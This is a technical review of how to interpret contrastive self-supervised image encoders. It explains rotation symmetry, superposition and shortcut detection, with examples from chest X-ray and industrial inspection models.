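# Interpretability of self-supervised contrastive representations in safety-critical applications

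## Contrastive embeddings and why their users need to inspect them

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network, called an encoder, turns an input such as a photograph or an X-ray into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts the encoder until two altered versions of the same image get similar embeddings and versions of different images get dissimilar ones. The method is appealing largely because hospitals and factories usually have more images than their experts have time to label.

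A typical embedding is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, each of which is one dimension. Classifiers that take these vectors as input work well, but a single dimension usually doesn't correspond to anything a person can name, so a radiologist or quality inspector cannot tell from the vector what a prediction is based on.

### How an encoder learns from pairs

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which much later work uses as its reference point. Each training step takes a batch of N images and makes two versions of each, called views, by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of different images form negative pairs. Each view therefore has one positive partner and 2(N−1) negatives, or 16,382 negatives in a batch of 8,192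 images.

The encoder turns every view into a vector, and the program measures how similar the vectors are, usually by cosine similarity. This is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A loss function combines these similarities into one number, which is high when positive partners are hard to pick out. The program then adjusts the encoder's weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch.

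The standard loss is InfoNCE, a name that comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For one view with one positive partner and K negatives, in the form that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_0/\tau)}{\sum_{i=0}^{K} \exp(s_i/\tau)}$$

Here $s_0$ is the similarity to the positive partner, $s_1$ to $s_K$ are the similarities to the negatives, and $\tau$ is a positive constant called the temperature. Training averages the loss over many views. The fraction can be read as the probability that a classifier choosing among all $K+1$ candidates would assign to the true partner.

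Suppose the positive similarity is 0.8, the two negative similarities are 0.2 and 0.0, and the temperature is 0.2. Dividing the similarities by the temperature gives 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The positive partner gets a probability of 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94, and the loss, which is the negative log of the unrounded probability, is about 0.066. If the positive similarity were only 0.2, the probability would be 0.42 and the loss 0.86.

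In the gradient that Chen and colleagues derive, each negative pushes the view away in proportion to its probability, so the negative with similarity 0.2 pushes 2.7 times as hard as the one with similarity 0.0. A low temperature increases these differences. At a temperature of 1, the same three similarities would give the positive partner a probability of just 0.50.

The contrastive loss depends only on similarities between whole embedding vectors. It has no term for any particular dimension, and rotating all the embeddings together leaves it unchanged.

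### The choice of views and the layer before the loss

Contrastive training uses no image labels, but its designers choose which alterations should count as leaving an image the same. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (Lee, 2025) treats that choice as a form of supervision, since it determines which differences the encoder should ignore. In SimCLR, for example, two crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, and Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone suffice to tell images apart. An encoder can then solve the training task without representing any object, so they distorted the colours as well.

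A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the embeddings while the encoder stays frozen. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, probe accuracy rose from 59.6% with weak colour distortion to 63.2% at full strength. The same change slightly lowered the accuracy of an ordinary supervised network, from 77.0% to 75.7%.

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* that an encoder trained on colour-altered faces might retain whether a person is smiling but lose their hair colour. Users therefore cannot tell from agreement between views which later tasks remain solvable. A radiology team that borrows brightness distortion from photography may be training its encoder to discard density differences needed for diagnosis, and the loss would not reveal this.

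SimCLR further complicates inspection of the encoder by computing its loss on the output of a second, smaller network, the projector. The projector maps the encoder's output to another vector, and developers remove it after training. Chen and colleagues found that linear probes scored more than 10 percentage points higher on the encoder's output than on the projector's. They suspected that the projector discards information about whatever the image alterations change, and tested this by adding rotation to the alterations. A small classifier could then identify an image's rotation 67.6% of the time from the encoder's output but only 25.6% of the time from the projector's output, compared with 25% for guessing.

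A finding about the vectors used in the loss may not hold for the vectors that a hospital's classifier receives. Papers also name these vectors inconsistently, which makes them easier to confuse. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing et al., 2021) uses "embedding" for the projector's output and "representation" for the encoder's output, whereas many other papers use both words for the encoder's output.

### Encoders trained with text, and encoders trained without negatives

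CLIP, from OpenAI, keeps the contrastive loss but pairs images with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes training an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. A batch of N pairs has N×N possible matches between an image and a text, of which N are correct. Training raises the cosine similarity of the correct matches and lowers that of the rest. The batch size of 32,768 gives about a billion possible matches per step. Each encoder has a single linear map into the shared space in place of SimCLR's projector.

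CLIP embeds images and texts in the same space, so it can classify images without further training. The user embeds the class names as text and picks the name closest to the image. This connection to language, which SimCLR lacks, applies to the whole vector and does not name its separate dimensions. Whether CLIP counts as self-supervised is debatable, since people wrote the captions; Radford and colleagues note that closely related methods have been called everything from "unsupervised" to "supervised".

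Other encoders learn from two views of an image but use no negatives at all. They need some other safeguard against collapse, the useless solution in which every image gets the same vector and all views agree perfectly. Barlow Twins looks at the correlations, across a batch, between the projector's output dimensions for one set of views and those for the other. Writing $C_{ij}$ for the correlation between dimension i on one side and dimension j on the other, its loss is

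$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The left-hand sum penalises each dimension for differing across the two views. The right-hand sum, weighted by λ, penalises correlation between different dimensions, which rules out collapse. Zbontar and colleagues compare its role to that of the negatives in InfoNCE. Reducing these correlations may do little to make dimensions readable, because the penalty applies to the projector's output and two uncorrelated dimensions can each still mix several concepts.

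DINO avoids collapse differently. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) train a student network to match the output of a teacher network whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops of an image, while the student also receives small ones, so the student has to match the teacher's output for a large crop when given only a small one. Subtracting a running average from the teacher's output stops one dimension from dominating, and a low temperature stops the output from becoming uniform. Strictly speaking, neither Barlow Twins nor DINO is contrastive, but they matter here because developers use them for the same tasks as contrastive encoders, and much of the evidence on whether such encoders can be inspected compares them with SimCLR and CLIP.

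### One encoder behind many predictions

Linear probes began as a test of embeddings, but people use embeddings in a similar way. They freeze a trained encoder and train a small model, the head, on its output. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) built Meta's large successor to DINO so that one frozen encoder could serve many tasks, and they cite histopathology and medical imaging among the fields that already benefit from such encoders. *Benchmarking DINOv3 for Multi-Task Stroke Analysis on Non-Contrast CT* (2025) applies this approach to brain scans, with one frozen encoder and a separate small head for each stroke task. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), the frozen encoder has 7 billion weights and the head about 2.1 million, so more than 99.9% of the weights behind each prediction were fixed before anyone chose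 the medical task.

The practice is still spreading. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding frozen DINOv3 features to CLIP features raised accuracy from 80.6% to 87.1% with 16 labelled examples per class. A reviewer of such a system needs to examine both encoders.

A good linear probe score does little to help a reviewer inspect an embedding. The probe multiplies every dimension by a weight and adds up the results, so it can recover a concept spread across hundreds of dimensions. Luthra and colleagues define a measure of how much of a task an embedding retains, and show that no invertible change of coordinates alters it. An encoder with one dimension per concept would in principle support linear probes no better than those on a copy whose dimensions are an invertible linear mixture of the originals.

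Every head trained on a shared encoder may inherit the encoder's faults, whereas a fault in a supervised classifier affects only one task. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel et al., 2024) examines encoders that represent images as similar for the wrong reasons, including one for X-rays that relied on text printed on the scans. The teams that build heads on such an encoder may never have seen its pretraining data. Repairing the encoder can benefit all the heads that use it.

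### What a wrong prediction costs

Emergency radiology already uses models that are shared across many tasks. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Aidoc software that flags urgent abdominal CT scans (FDA, 2026). Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage*, which reproduces the device's official indications, lists 11 findings, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction, liver injury and pelvic fracture. Aidoc (2026) attributes all 11 to a single foundation model, a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks. The company's announcement doesn't give the pretraining method, so the device is an example of a shared encoder but not necessarily of contrastive training. The FDA summary that Innolitics (2026) reproduces describes algorithms "fine tuned from a foundation model", meaning that further training adjusted the weights for each finding. Fine-tuning may remove a fault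 inherited from the foundation model or leave it in place. The FDA cleared chest X-ray software in September 2026, and *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes this as reportedly one of the first clearances for software derived from a foundation model.

Aidoc reports a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98% across the 11 findings. These figures are high, but about 3 in 100 positive scans still go unflagged. Emergency departments typically read scans in order of arrival, so a patient whose bowel obstruction is missed waits in the ordinary queue. False flags also take up time. If they occurred independently, a specificity of 98% for each of the 11 findings would produce at least one false flag on about a fifth of clean scans. With a shared encoder, they may instead be concentrated on the same scans. The study behind the clearance covered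 1,769 scans from six US sites. A hospital elsewhere would want to check whether its scanners and patients resemble those in the study, and whether the flag for a bowel obstruction depends on the bowel or on something common in sick patients, such as a tube.

The industrial case is better documented, because Kauffmann and colleagues examined the detector itself, D2Neighbors, on a standard set of product photographs. D2Neighbors scores an item by how much its photograph differs, pixel by pixel, from photographs of faultless items, and it did well on five product types, including bottles and pills. When they replaced the software routine that shrinks the photographs with a smoother one, ordinarily considered better, the share of defective items that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Missed defects waste work at later stages of production and can lead to a recall. D2Neighbors contains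 no contrastive encoder, but PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, also lost accuracy after the change. An inspector would want to know beforehand which properties of the image the score depends on, and whether anything upstream of the camera software could alter them.

### Three things people mean by "interpretable"

The hospital and the factory would both ask for an interpretable model, but a developer could not tell from that word what to supply. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations after the fact. For embeddings, it helps to distinguish three questions: which part of this input mattered, whether the model will still work on new data, and what a given dimension means.

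A heatmap over an X-ray shows which parts of the image influenced the model's output. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) classes such local explanations as descriptions of how a model behaved in a particular case, not of its inner workings. They help a doctor decide whether to trust a single flag. But they cover only images someone has already looked at, and a reviewer who approves a system for a year of use cares mostly about images that haven't been taken yet.

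Performing well on new data is a different property from interpretability, although some authors use the word to cover both. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey with an application to insurance, lists "transferability", the ability to adapt to slightly different situations, among the criteria of an interpretable model. But a hospital can measure a model's accuracy at a new site without understanding the model, and a sensible heatmap does not guarantee that the accuracy will last. For example, the pixel heatmaps for the detector D2Neighbors fell largely on the real defects, with some weight on the background, yet the detector failed when the resizing changed. Kauffmann and colleagues found the cause only after they also broke the explanation down by spatial frequency. Much of the background's contribution came from very fine detail, which the new resizing routine smoothed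 away. An explanation can therefore reveal that a model is fragile, provided it describes the features that cause the fragility, which in this case were spatial frequencies.

Knowing what a dimension means would give a reviewer a more general check. If one dimension stood for printed text, the reviewer could look up its weight in every head that uses the encoder, without waiting for a suspicious image. This is close to what *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls decomposability, the ability to explain each part of a model, which requires every input to the model to be readily interpretable. A linear probe on contrastive embeddings is simple but doesn't meet this requirement, because its readable weights multiply quantities that have no known meaning. In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected the images with the highest values along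 single dimensions of a conventional contrastive encoder, and found deer and airplanes in the same dimension.

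## Why a single dimension of a contrastive embedding has no fixed meaning

The same dimension can encode both deer and airplanes because rotating all the embeddings together leaves the contrastive loss unchanged. Wang and colleagues call this property rotation symmetry and consider it an important cause of dimensions that are hard to interpret. An encoder may also represent more concepts than it has dimensions, in which case some dimensions must encode several.

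### The rotation theorem

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. For vectors of length 1, it equals their cosine similarity. Wang and colleagues' theorem applies to any loss that depends on the embeddings only through dot products or distances, with no further constraint on the embeddings. If an encoder $f$ minimises such a loss, so does the encoder that outputs $Rf(x)$, where $R$ is a rotation matrix that is the same for every input $x$.

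The proof takes one line. Every rotation matrix satisfies $R^\top R = I$, where $R^\top$ is $R$ with its rows and columns swapped and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$(Rf(x))^\top (Rf(x')) = f(x)^\top R^\top R f(x') = f(x)^\top f(x')$$

All dot products therefore stay the same, and so do distances, because the squared distance between vectors $a$ and $b$ is $a^\top a + b^\top b - 2a^\top b$. Since every number that enters the loss is unchanged, the loss is unchanged too.

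InfoNCE and most other contrastive losses meet the theorem's condition. *CCAR* (2026) gives the result for all orthogonal matrices, including reflections, and extends it to supervised contrastive learning. There, labels determine which images form positive pairs, but the loss still contains only dot products, so labelling the training images would not fix the directions of the axes.

Suppose a two-dimensional encoder gives every photograph of a cat the vector (1, 0) and every photograph of a car the vector (0, 1). A reviewer could easily interpret this encoder, because each dimension corresponds to one object. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes the cat vector to (0.71, 0.71) and the car vector to (−0.71, 0.71). Both still have length 1 and their dot product is still 0, so the loss is the same. But the first dimension is now positive for cats and negative for cars, and the second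 is 0.71 for both, so it no longer distinguishes them.

Rotating all the embeddings together leaves a standard contrastive loss unchanged, so training has no reason to prefer one rotation over another. A rotation is set by one angle in two dimensions and by 130,816 angles in 512 dimensions, and almost every choice mixes the axes. Two training runs may therefore produce similar embeddings in different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found something close to this in small language models trained from different random starting points. In Pythia-70m, at most 8% of the features found in one copy had a correlation above 0.5 with their activity in another copy. After a rotation to align the copies, the share was between 15% and 51%, depending on the place in the network. Rotation accounted for much of the mismatch, though not all of it. If contrastive encoders behave similarly, a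 list of what each dimension means would no longer be valid after retraining.

### Contrastive learning as matrix factorization

The theorem establishes that many solutions are equally good but doesn't describe them. For that, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, replaced InfoNCE with a loss that is easier to analyse:

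$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $x^+$ is a positive partner of $x$, and $x^-$ is an independently drawn view, or negative. The loss falls when positive partners have a large dot product and rises when $x$ and a negative have a dot product far from zero. Encoders trained with this loss performed about as well as those trained with SimCLR.

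Now imagine a table with a row and a column for every possible view. Its entry for $x$ and $x'$ is $P(x,x')$, the probability that a randomly drawn positive pair consists of these two views. Dividing each entry by $\sqrt{P(x)P(x')}$, where $P(x)$ is the overall frequency of $x$, gives a matrix $\bar{A}$. Let $F$ be the matrix whose row for $x$ is $\sqrt{P(x)}\,f(x)$. HaoChen and colleagues prove that

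$$\|\bar{A} - FF^\top\|^2 = \mathcal{L}(f) + \text{constant}$$

The left side adds up the squared differences between the entries of $\bar{A}$ and those of $FF^\top$. Each squared difference expands into three terms:

$$\frac{P(x,x')^2}{P(x)P(x')} - 2P(x,x')\,f(x)^\top f(x') + P(x)P(x')\left(f(x)^\top f(x')\right)^2$$

The first term does not depend on the encoder. Summed over the whole table, the second term gives the positive-pair part of the loss and the third gives the negative-pair part. Minimising the loss is therefore a form of matrix factorization, which approximates $\bar{A}$ by $FF^\top$, where $F$ is a smaller matrix. There are too many possible views to store $\bar{A}$, so the network learns to compute the rows of $F$ instead.

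By a classical theorem, the best $F$ with $k$ columns is the matrix of the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $\bar{A}$, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, multiplied by an arbitrary orthogonal matrix, which is the rotation symmetry again. Wang and colleagues note that the eigenvectors themselves usually have few zero entries and mix positive and negative values.

A table with just two views shows why. Let cat and car be equally common, and let one positive pair in ten join a cat to a car, because some photographs show a cat sitting on a car. Then

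$$\bar{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (−1, 1), with eigenvalues 1 and 0.8. The rows of $F$ are therefore (0.71, −0.63) for the cat and (0.71, 0.63) for the car. One dimension is the same for both, and the other differs only in sign. Rotating the rows by 45 degrees gives (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95), which a person could interpret almost at a glance. Both versions reproduce $\bar{A}$ exactly, apart from rounding, so they have the same loss even though the second is easier to interpret. HaoChen and colleagues point out that the eigenvectors become sparse and follow the classes when no positive pair joins examples from different classes. Even then, every rotation of that solution has the same loss.

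The equality with matrix factorization is exact for the spectral loss but not for InfoNCE. Still, Wang and colleagues found that almost all values in SimCLR embeddings were non-zero. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports a result that this density explains. The paper takes the images on which a dimension is non-zero and calculates the share that belongs to the most frequent class. For a standard contrastive encoder, the share was 10% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 equally large classes, and 1% on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes. A dimension that is never zero gets these scores whatever it responds to, because the calculation then includes every image. The figures therefore confirm that the embeddings are dense but do not measure how badly the concepts mix.

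### More concepts than dimensions

Anyone who knew the right rotation could undo it and recover one concept per dimension, provided there were enough dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that if features outnumber neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron. Networks can still represent the extra features by having features share dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks.

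*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. A cat in the image adds 1 to the dimension's value, and a car subtracts 1. A readout that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero detects cats, and the same readout with the sign reversed detects cars. Both fail only when an image contains a cat and a car, because the two cancel to 0, the same value as an image with neither. If each appears independently in 1% of images, this happens in one image in 10,000, and each readout explains about 99% of the variation in its feature. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features are. So if a reviewer's linear probe for printed text scores poorly, the embedding may still encode printed text.

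The overlap between features can be slight in larger spaces. A bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that any 5,000 feature directions in 512 dimensions must include a pair whose cosine similarity is at least 0.04 in absolute value. Interference that small may do a network little harm when few features occur together, but no rotation can give all 5,000 features their own axis.

Rotation alone can make a dimension respond to both deer and airplanes, so such a response is not evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues use a definition of superposition that requires the feature directions to overlap, which excludes the rotated cat and car. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns against inferring superposition from neurons that respond to several concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks. For contrastive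 encoders, the rotation symmetry of the loss has been proved, while superposition in a given network is a plausible hypothesis.

### How far the argument reaches

Rotation destroys no information, so linear probes work as well as before. A probe that detects cats in the original example has weights (1, 0). After the rotation, weights of (0.71, 0.71) give the same scores, 1 for the cat and 0 for the car. *Network Dissection* (2017) rotated a layer inside an image classifier and concluded that a network can be accurate with or without interpretable units.

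Concepts may therefore still lie along directions that don't align with the axes. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for such directions after rescaling the embeddings. They applied a different random rotation to each image's vector, which scrambles any preferred directions, and compared the results with the unrotated vectors. They found clear preferred directions in embeddings of ImageNet photographs but not in embeddings of pure noise images (p = 0.62 and 0.81 on the two test statistics).

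Zhao and colleagues then used a method called Varimax to find a single rotation of the leading directions that pushes most values towards zero. One rotated direction grouped images of butterflies feeding on flowers, whereas the unrotated directions mixed furniture with animals. They also applied the directions to Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs that tests whether a classifier relies on the background. When they rebuilt each embedding from 50 directions, leaving out those associated with backgrounds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding with all 50 gave only 39.0%, so the gain came from removing the background directions. They used text descriptions to decide which directions to drop, which is possible with CLIP but not with SimCLR.

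The guarantee for Varimax, a rotation chosen after training, assumes that concepts vary independently and take extreme values more often than they would under a bell curve. Independence is a strong assumption for X-rays, where tubes and severe illness often appear together. In a simulated system whose underlying variables followed a bell curve with equal spread in every direction, *DSReg* (2026) found that Varimax and two similar methods did no better than leaving the vectors unrotated.

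The theorem concerns the loss, and other parts of training, such as the architecture, can favour particular axes. A network whose last step replaces negative values with zero cannot output the rotated car (−0.71, 0.71). SimCLR's usual encoder, a ResNet, outputs averages of such non-negative values, so the symmetry applies more directly to the projector's output than to the encoder's output, which a hospital would use. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that rotating a hidden layer of ResNet-50 reduced the number of units that matched a nameable concept. In a version without the zeroing step, rotation caused no such reduction, but far fewer units matched a concept even before rotation.

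The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, can have a similar effect. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that some coordinates in a language model had unusually large values, although the theory of its architecture implied that no coordinate should be special. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, a common optimizer that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains how Adam differs from plain gradient descent with a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one. Unusually large values distinguish some coordinates from the others but do not give them a nameable meaning.

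Changing the loss is a more deliberate way to fix the axes. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) requires the first dimension to be useful alone, then the first two together, and so on up to the full vector. In a linear model with suitable constraints, this leaves only the sign of each dimension undetermined. If the loss covers only some lengths, such as 2, 4 and 8, the dimensions within each block (1–2, 3–4 and 5–8) can still be rotated together. The method orders dimensions by usefulness, but this does not guarantee that each one represents a concept. Talukder and colleagues leave contrastive losses to future work. Wang and colleagues instead require every embedding value to be non-negative.

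### What a reviewer loses

If each dimension had a readable meaning, a reviewer could name them all and delete any that the model should not use. In the example of the rotated cat and car, deleting either dimension fails to remove "car" while keeping "cat". Setting the first dimension to zero turns both objects into (0, 0.71), which makes them indistinguishable. Setting the second to zero leaves 0.71 for the cat and −0.71 for the car, so the car is as easy to detect as before.

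Deleting dimensions from a larger embedding may have little effect. Wang and colleagues discarded a random three quarters of the 2,048 dimensions of a standard contrastive embedding, and linear probe accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell only from 66.8% to 66.2%. If a hospital zeroed a few dimensions because they responded to printed text, the remaining dimensions could easily carry enough of that signal for a classifier to use.

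The hospital could instead collect scans with and without printed text, estimate the direction that separates them, and remove that direction from every embedding. This can work if the concept is encoded linearly, but someone must first suspect that the text is a problem. If the classifier also relies on a tube that nobody has thought to check for, inspecting the embedding's dimensions one by one is unlikely to reveal that reliance.

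## Testing an encoder for shortcuts before it is used

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but should not decide it, such as text printed on an X-ray. Reviewers can look for shortcuts by studying the similarities between whole embeddings, which stay the same when the embedding space is rotated, so they do not need to interpret any single dimension. Without retraining the encoder, they can trace the similarity of two images back to the regions that produced it, or check whether an image's nearest neighbours share its disease or only its hospital.

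### Tracing a similarity back to the image

Most heatmaps explain a single output, such as a classifier's score for pneumonia. An encoder without a head has no such output. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore use a method called BiLRP to explain the similarity between two images, which they measure with the dot product.

BiLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides one output of a network among its input pixels. LRP works backwards from the output, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it in proportion to their contributions, until the shares reach the pixels.

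To explain a similarity, BiLRP runs LRP on every dimension of both embeddings. For dimension $k$, this gives one list of pixel shares for image $x$ and another for image $x'$. Multiplying each entry in the first list by each entry in the second gives a table of pixel pairs. Adding up the tables for all dimensions gives the explanation:

$$\text{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

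Here $\Phi_k(x)$ is the value of dimension $k$ for image $x$, and $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one array by every entry of the other. For 224 by 224 pixel images, the table has about 2.5 billion entries. Kauffmann and colleagues sum these over pairs of pixel patches, drop the pairs with values near zero, and draw the rest as lines between the two images.

Suppose an encoder has two dimensions and each X-ray has two regions, a printed label and the lungs. The regions contribute as follows:

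| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scan A, label | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Scan A, lungs | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Scan B, label | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Scan B, lungs | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both scans have the embedding (0.7, 0.3), so their similarity is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The two labels account for 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.0 × 0.1 = 0.30 of this, and the two pairs of lungs for 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. The remaining 0.20 comes from pairing the label in one scan with the lungs in the other. A reviewer would see that pairing the two printed labels produces just over half of the similarity.

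The explanation can be clear even when the individual embedding dimensions are not interpretable. In a purely linear encoder, $\Phi(x) = Wx$, the entry for pixel $i$ of one image and pixel $j$ of the other is $x_i x'_j (W^\top W)_{ij}$. Rotating the embeddings does not change $W^\top W$, so every entry stays the same. In a deep network, the result also depends on the rule that LRP applies at each layer. Kauffmann and colleagues used a software library's default settings.

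### Printed text on chest X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. To imitate the early pandemic, when scans of COVID-19 patients were scarce, they merged two collections. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gathered the first, 2,597 chest X-rays, between 1992 and 2015, so none came from COVID-19 patients. The second, a public collection on GitHub, had 535 scans from many sources, 342 of them from COVID-19 patients.

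A linear classifier on the frozen embeddings reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative scans. It classified every NIH scan in the test set correctly, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub scans was only 75.2%, and it flagged 40% of the negative GitHub scans as COVID-19.

The 40% false alarm rate is imprecise because only 25 of the 140 test scans were negative scans from GitHub. It corresponds to 10 false alarms, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 59%. Even the lower end is well above the rate on the NIH scans, where the classifier raised no false alarms.

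Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to identify a possible cause. When they compared pairs of COVID-positive scans, the similarity came from text-like markings in both. The encoder correctly represented the scans as similar, but it relied on features unrelated to the disease.

The fault affects the classifier because the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the new scan's similarities to the training scans, plus a constant. NIH supplied 2,552 of the 2,720 negative training scans, and heatmaps of the classifier showed that markings in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID-19. Negative GitHub scans had different markings, so they were less similar to most of the negative training scans, and the classifier often labeled them positive.

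A developer who knew where each scan came from could have found the problem by calculating accuracy separately for each source. BiLRP requires neither the source nor a diagnostic task, which makes it useful to a hospital that receives an encoder without its training data. But someone must look at pairs of images and decide whether the highlighted regions should matter. The published examples show that PubMedCLIP can match scans by their text, but not how often it does.

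Some shortcuts also cover the whole image, such as a difference in brightness or fine scanner noise, so a heatmap cannot locate them as it can a printed letter or a tube. The factory detector D2Neighbors had a fault of this kind because it relied on very fine detail.

An explanation can also look sensible to people but misrepresent what the network computes. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) compares heatmaps for ordinary image classifiers and for classifiers trained on labels with a contrastive loss. The contrastive networks' heatmaps tended to reflect the network's computation more faithfully and to change less when the input changed slightly. However, they differed less from one class to another, and the results were inconclusive on whether they matched human outlines of the objects. Because these networks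 were trained with labels and the heatmaps came from methods other than BiLRP, the findings are weak evidence about explanations of SimCLR or CLIP. A reviewer can test an explanation more directly by covering the highlighted text and measuring how far the similarity falls.

### Trucks, fish and a repair

Kauffmann and colleagues ran a similar check on ordinary photographs with CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, all with the same ResNet-50 architecture. They chose eight truck classes and 16 fish classes from ImageNet. BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity between two garbage trucks to a logo in the corner of both photographs, whereas the similarity in SimCLR and Barlow Twins came from the trucks themselves. In the fish photographs, the similarity in all three encoders came mostly from the people in the picture, with little contribution from the fish.

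They then altered the test data so that these cues no longer gave away the class. For trucks, they inserted a logo into every photograph. For fish, they kept only photographs with people in them and rebalanced the classes. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of linear classifiers on each encoder:

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish, people in every photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
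| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo lowered CLIP's score by 4.5 percentage points and the other networks' scores by at most 0.6, which fits the BiLRP result well. The fish result is harder to interpret because the supervised network also lost 2.0 points, so photographs with people may simply be more difficult. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points and SimCLR 3.6, but CLIP lost 2.7, barely more than the supervised network.

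Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the training methods. SimCLR and Barlow Twins can match most crops of a photograph using only a person at its centre, while printed words and faces help CLIP match images with captions. CLIP also learned from different images, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Either way, finding no shortcuts in one encoder is weak evidence that another has none.

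To repair CLIP, they searched an early layer for the feature maps that responded most strongly to text. A feature map is a grid of values showing where a pattern occurs in the image. Removing those maps raised accuracy on the trucks with added logos from 80.5% to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original photographs stayed about the same, at 85.2%. A similar repair worked for D2Neighbors: blurring its input raised its F1 score, which falls with both missed defects and false alarms, from 0.80 to 0.93 under the new resizing routine.

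A single feature map in this early layer can follow one pattern, unlike a dimension of a freely rotated embedding, because the layer replaces negative values with zero. The reported repair covers only the truck photographs, and it remains untested whether the repair would reduce PubMedCLIP's false alarms or harm tasks in which text matters.

### Tracing an embedding back to training examples

Heatmaps are of little use for data such as personal records, which have no regions to highlight. *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues, 2026) explains an embedding by listing the training examples that influenced it most. The method, KREPES, works for SimCLR, Barlow Twins and several related losses.

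KREPES first replaces the trained network with a simpler model that computes an embedding from similarities to selected training examples, called landmarks. Apart from a constant shift, the model is

$$f(x) = \sum_l k(x_l, x)\, a_l$$

where $x_l$ is a landmark, $a_l$ is a vector of weights for it, and $k$ measures similarity. The similarity comes from the original network. Two inputs are similar if small changes to the network's weights would alter their outputs in similar ways.

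The weights $a_l$ start at values that depend only on these similarities. KREPES then calculates a single step that would reduce the self-supervised loss. A landmark's influence on a new input is its similarity to that input multiplied by the size of the change this step would make to its weights, $k(x_l, x)\,\|\Delta a_l\|$.

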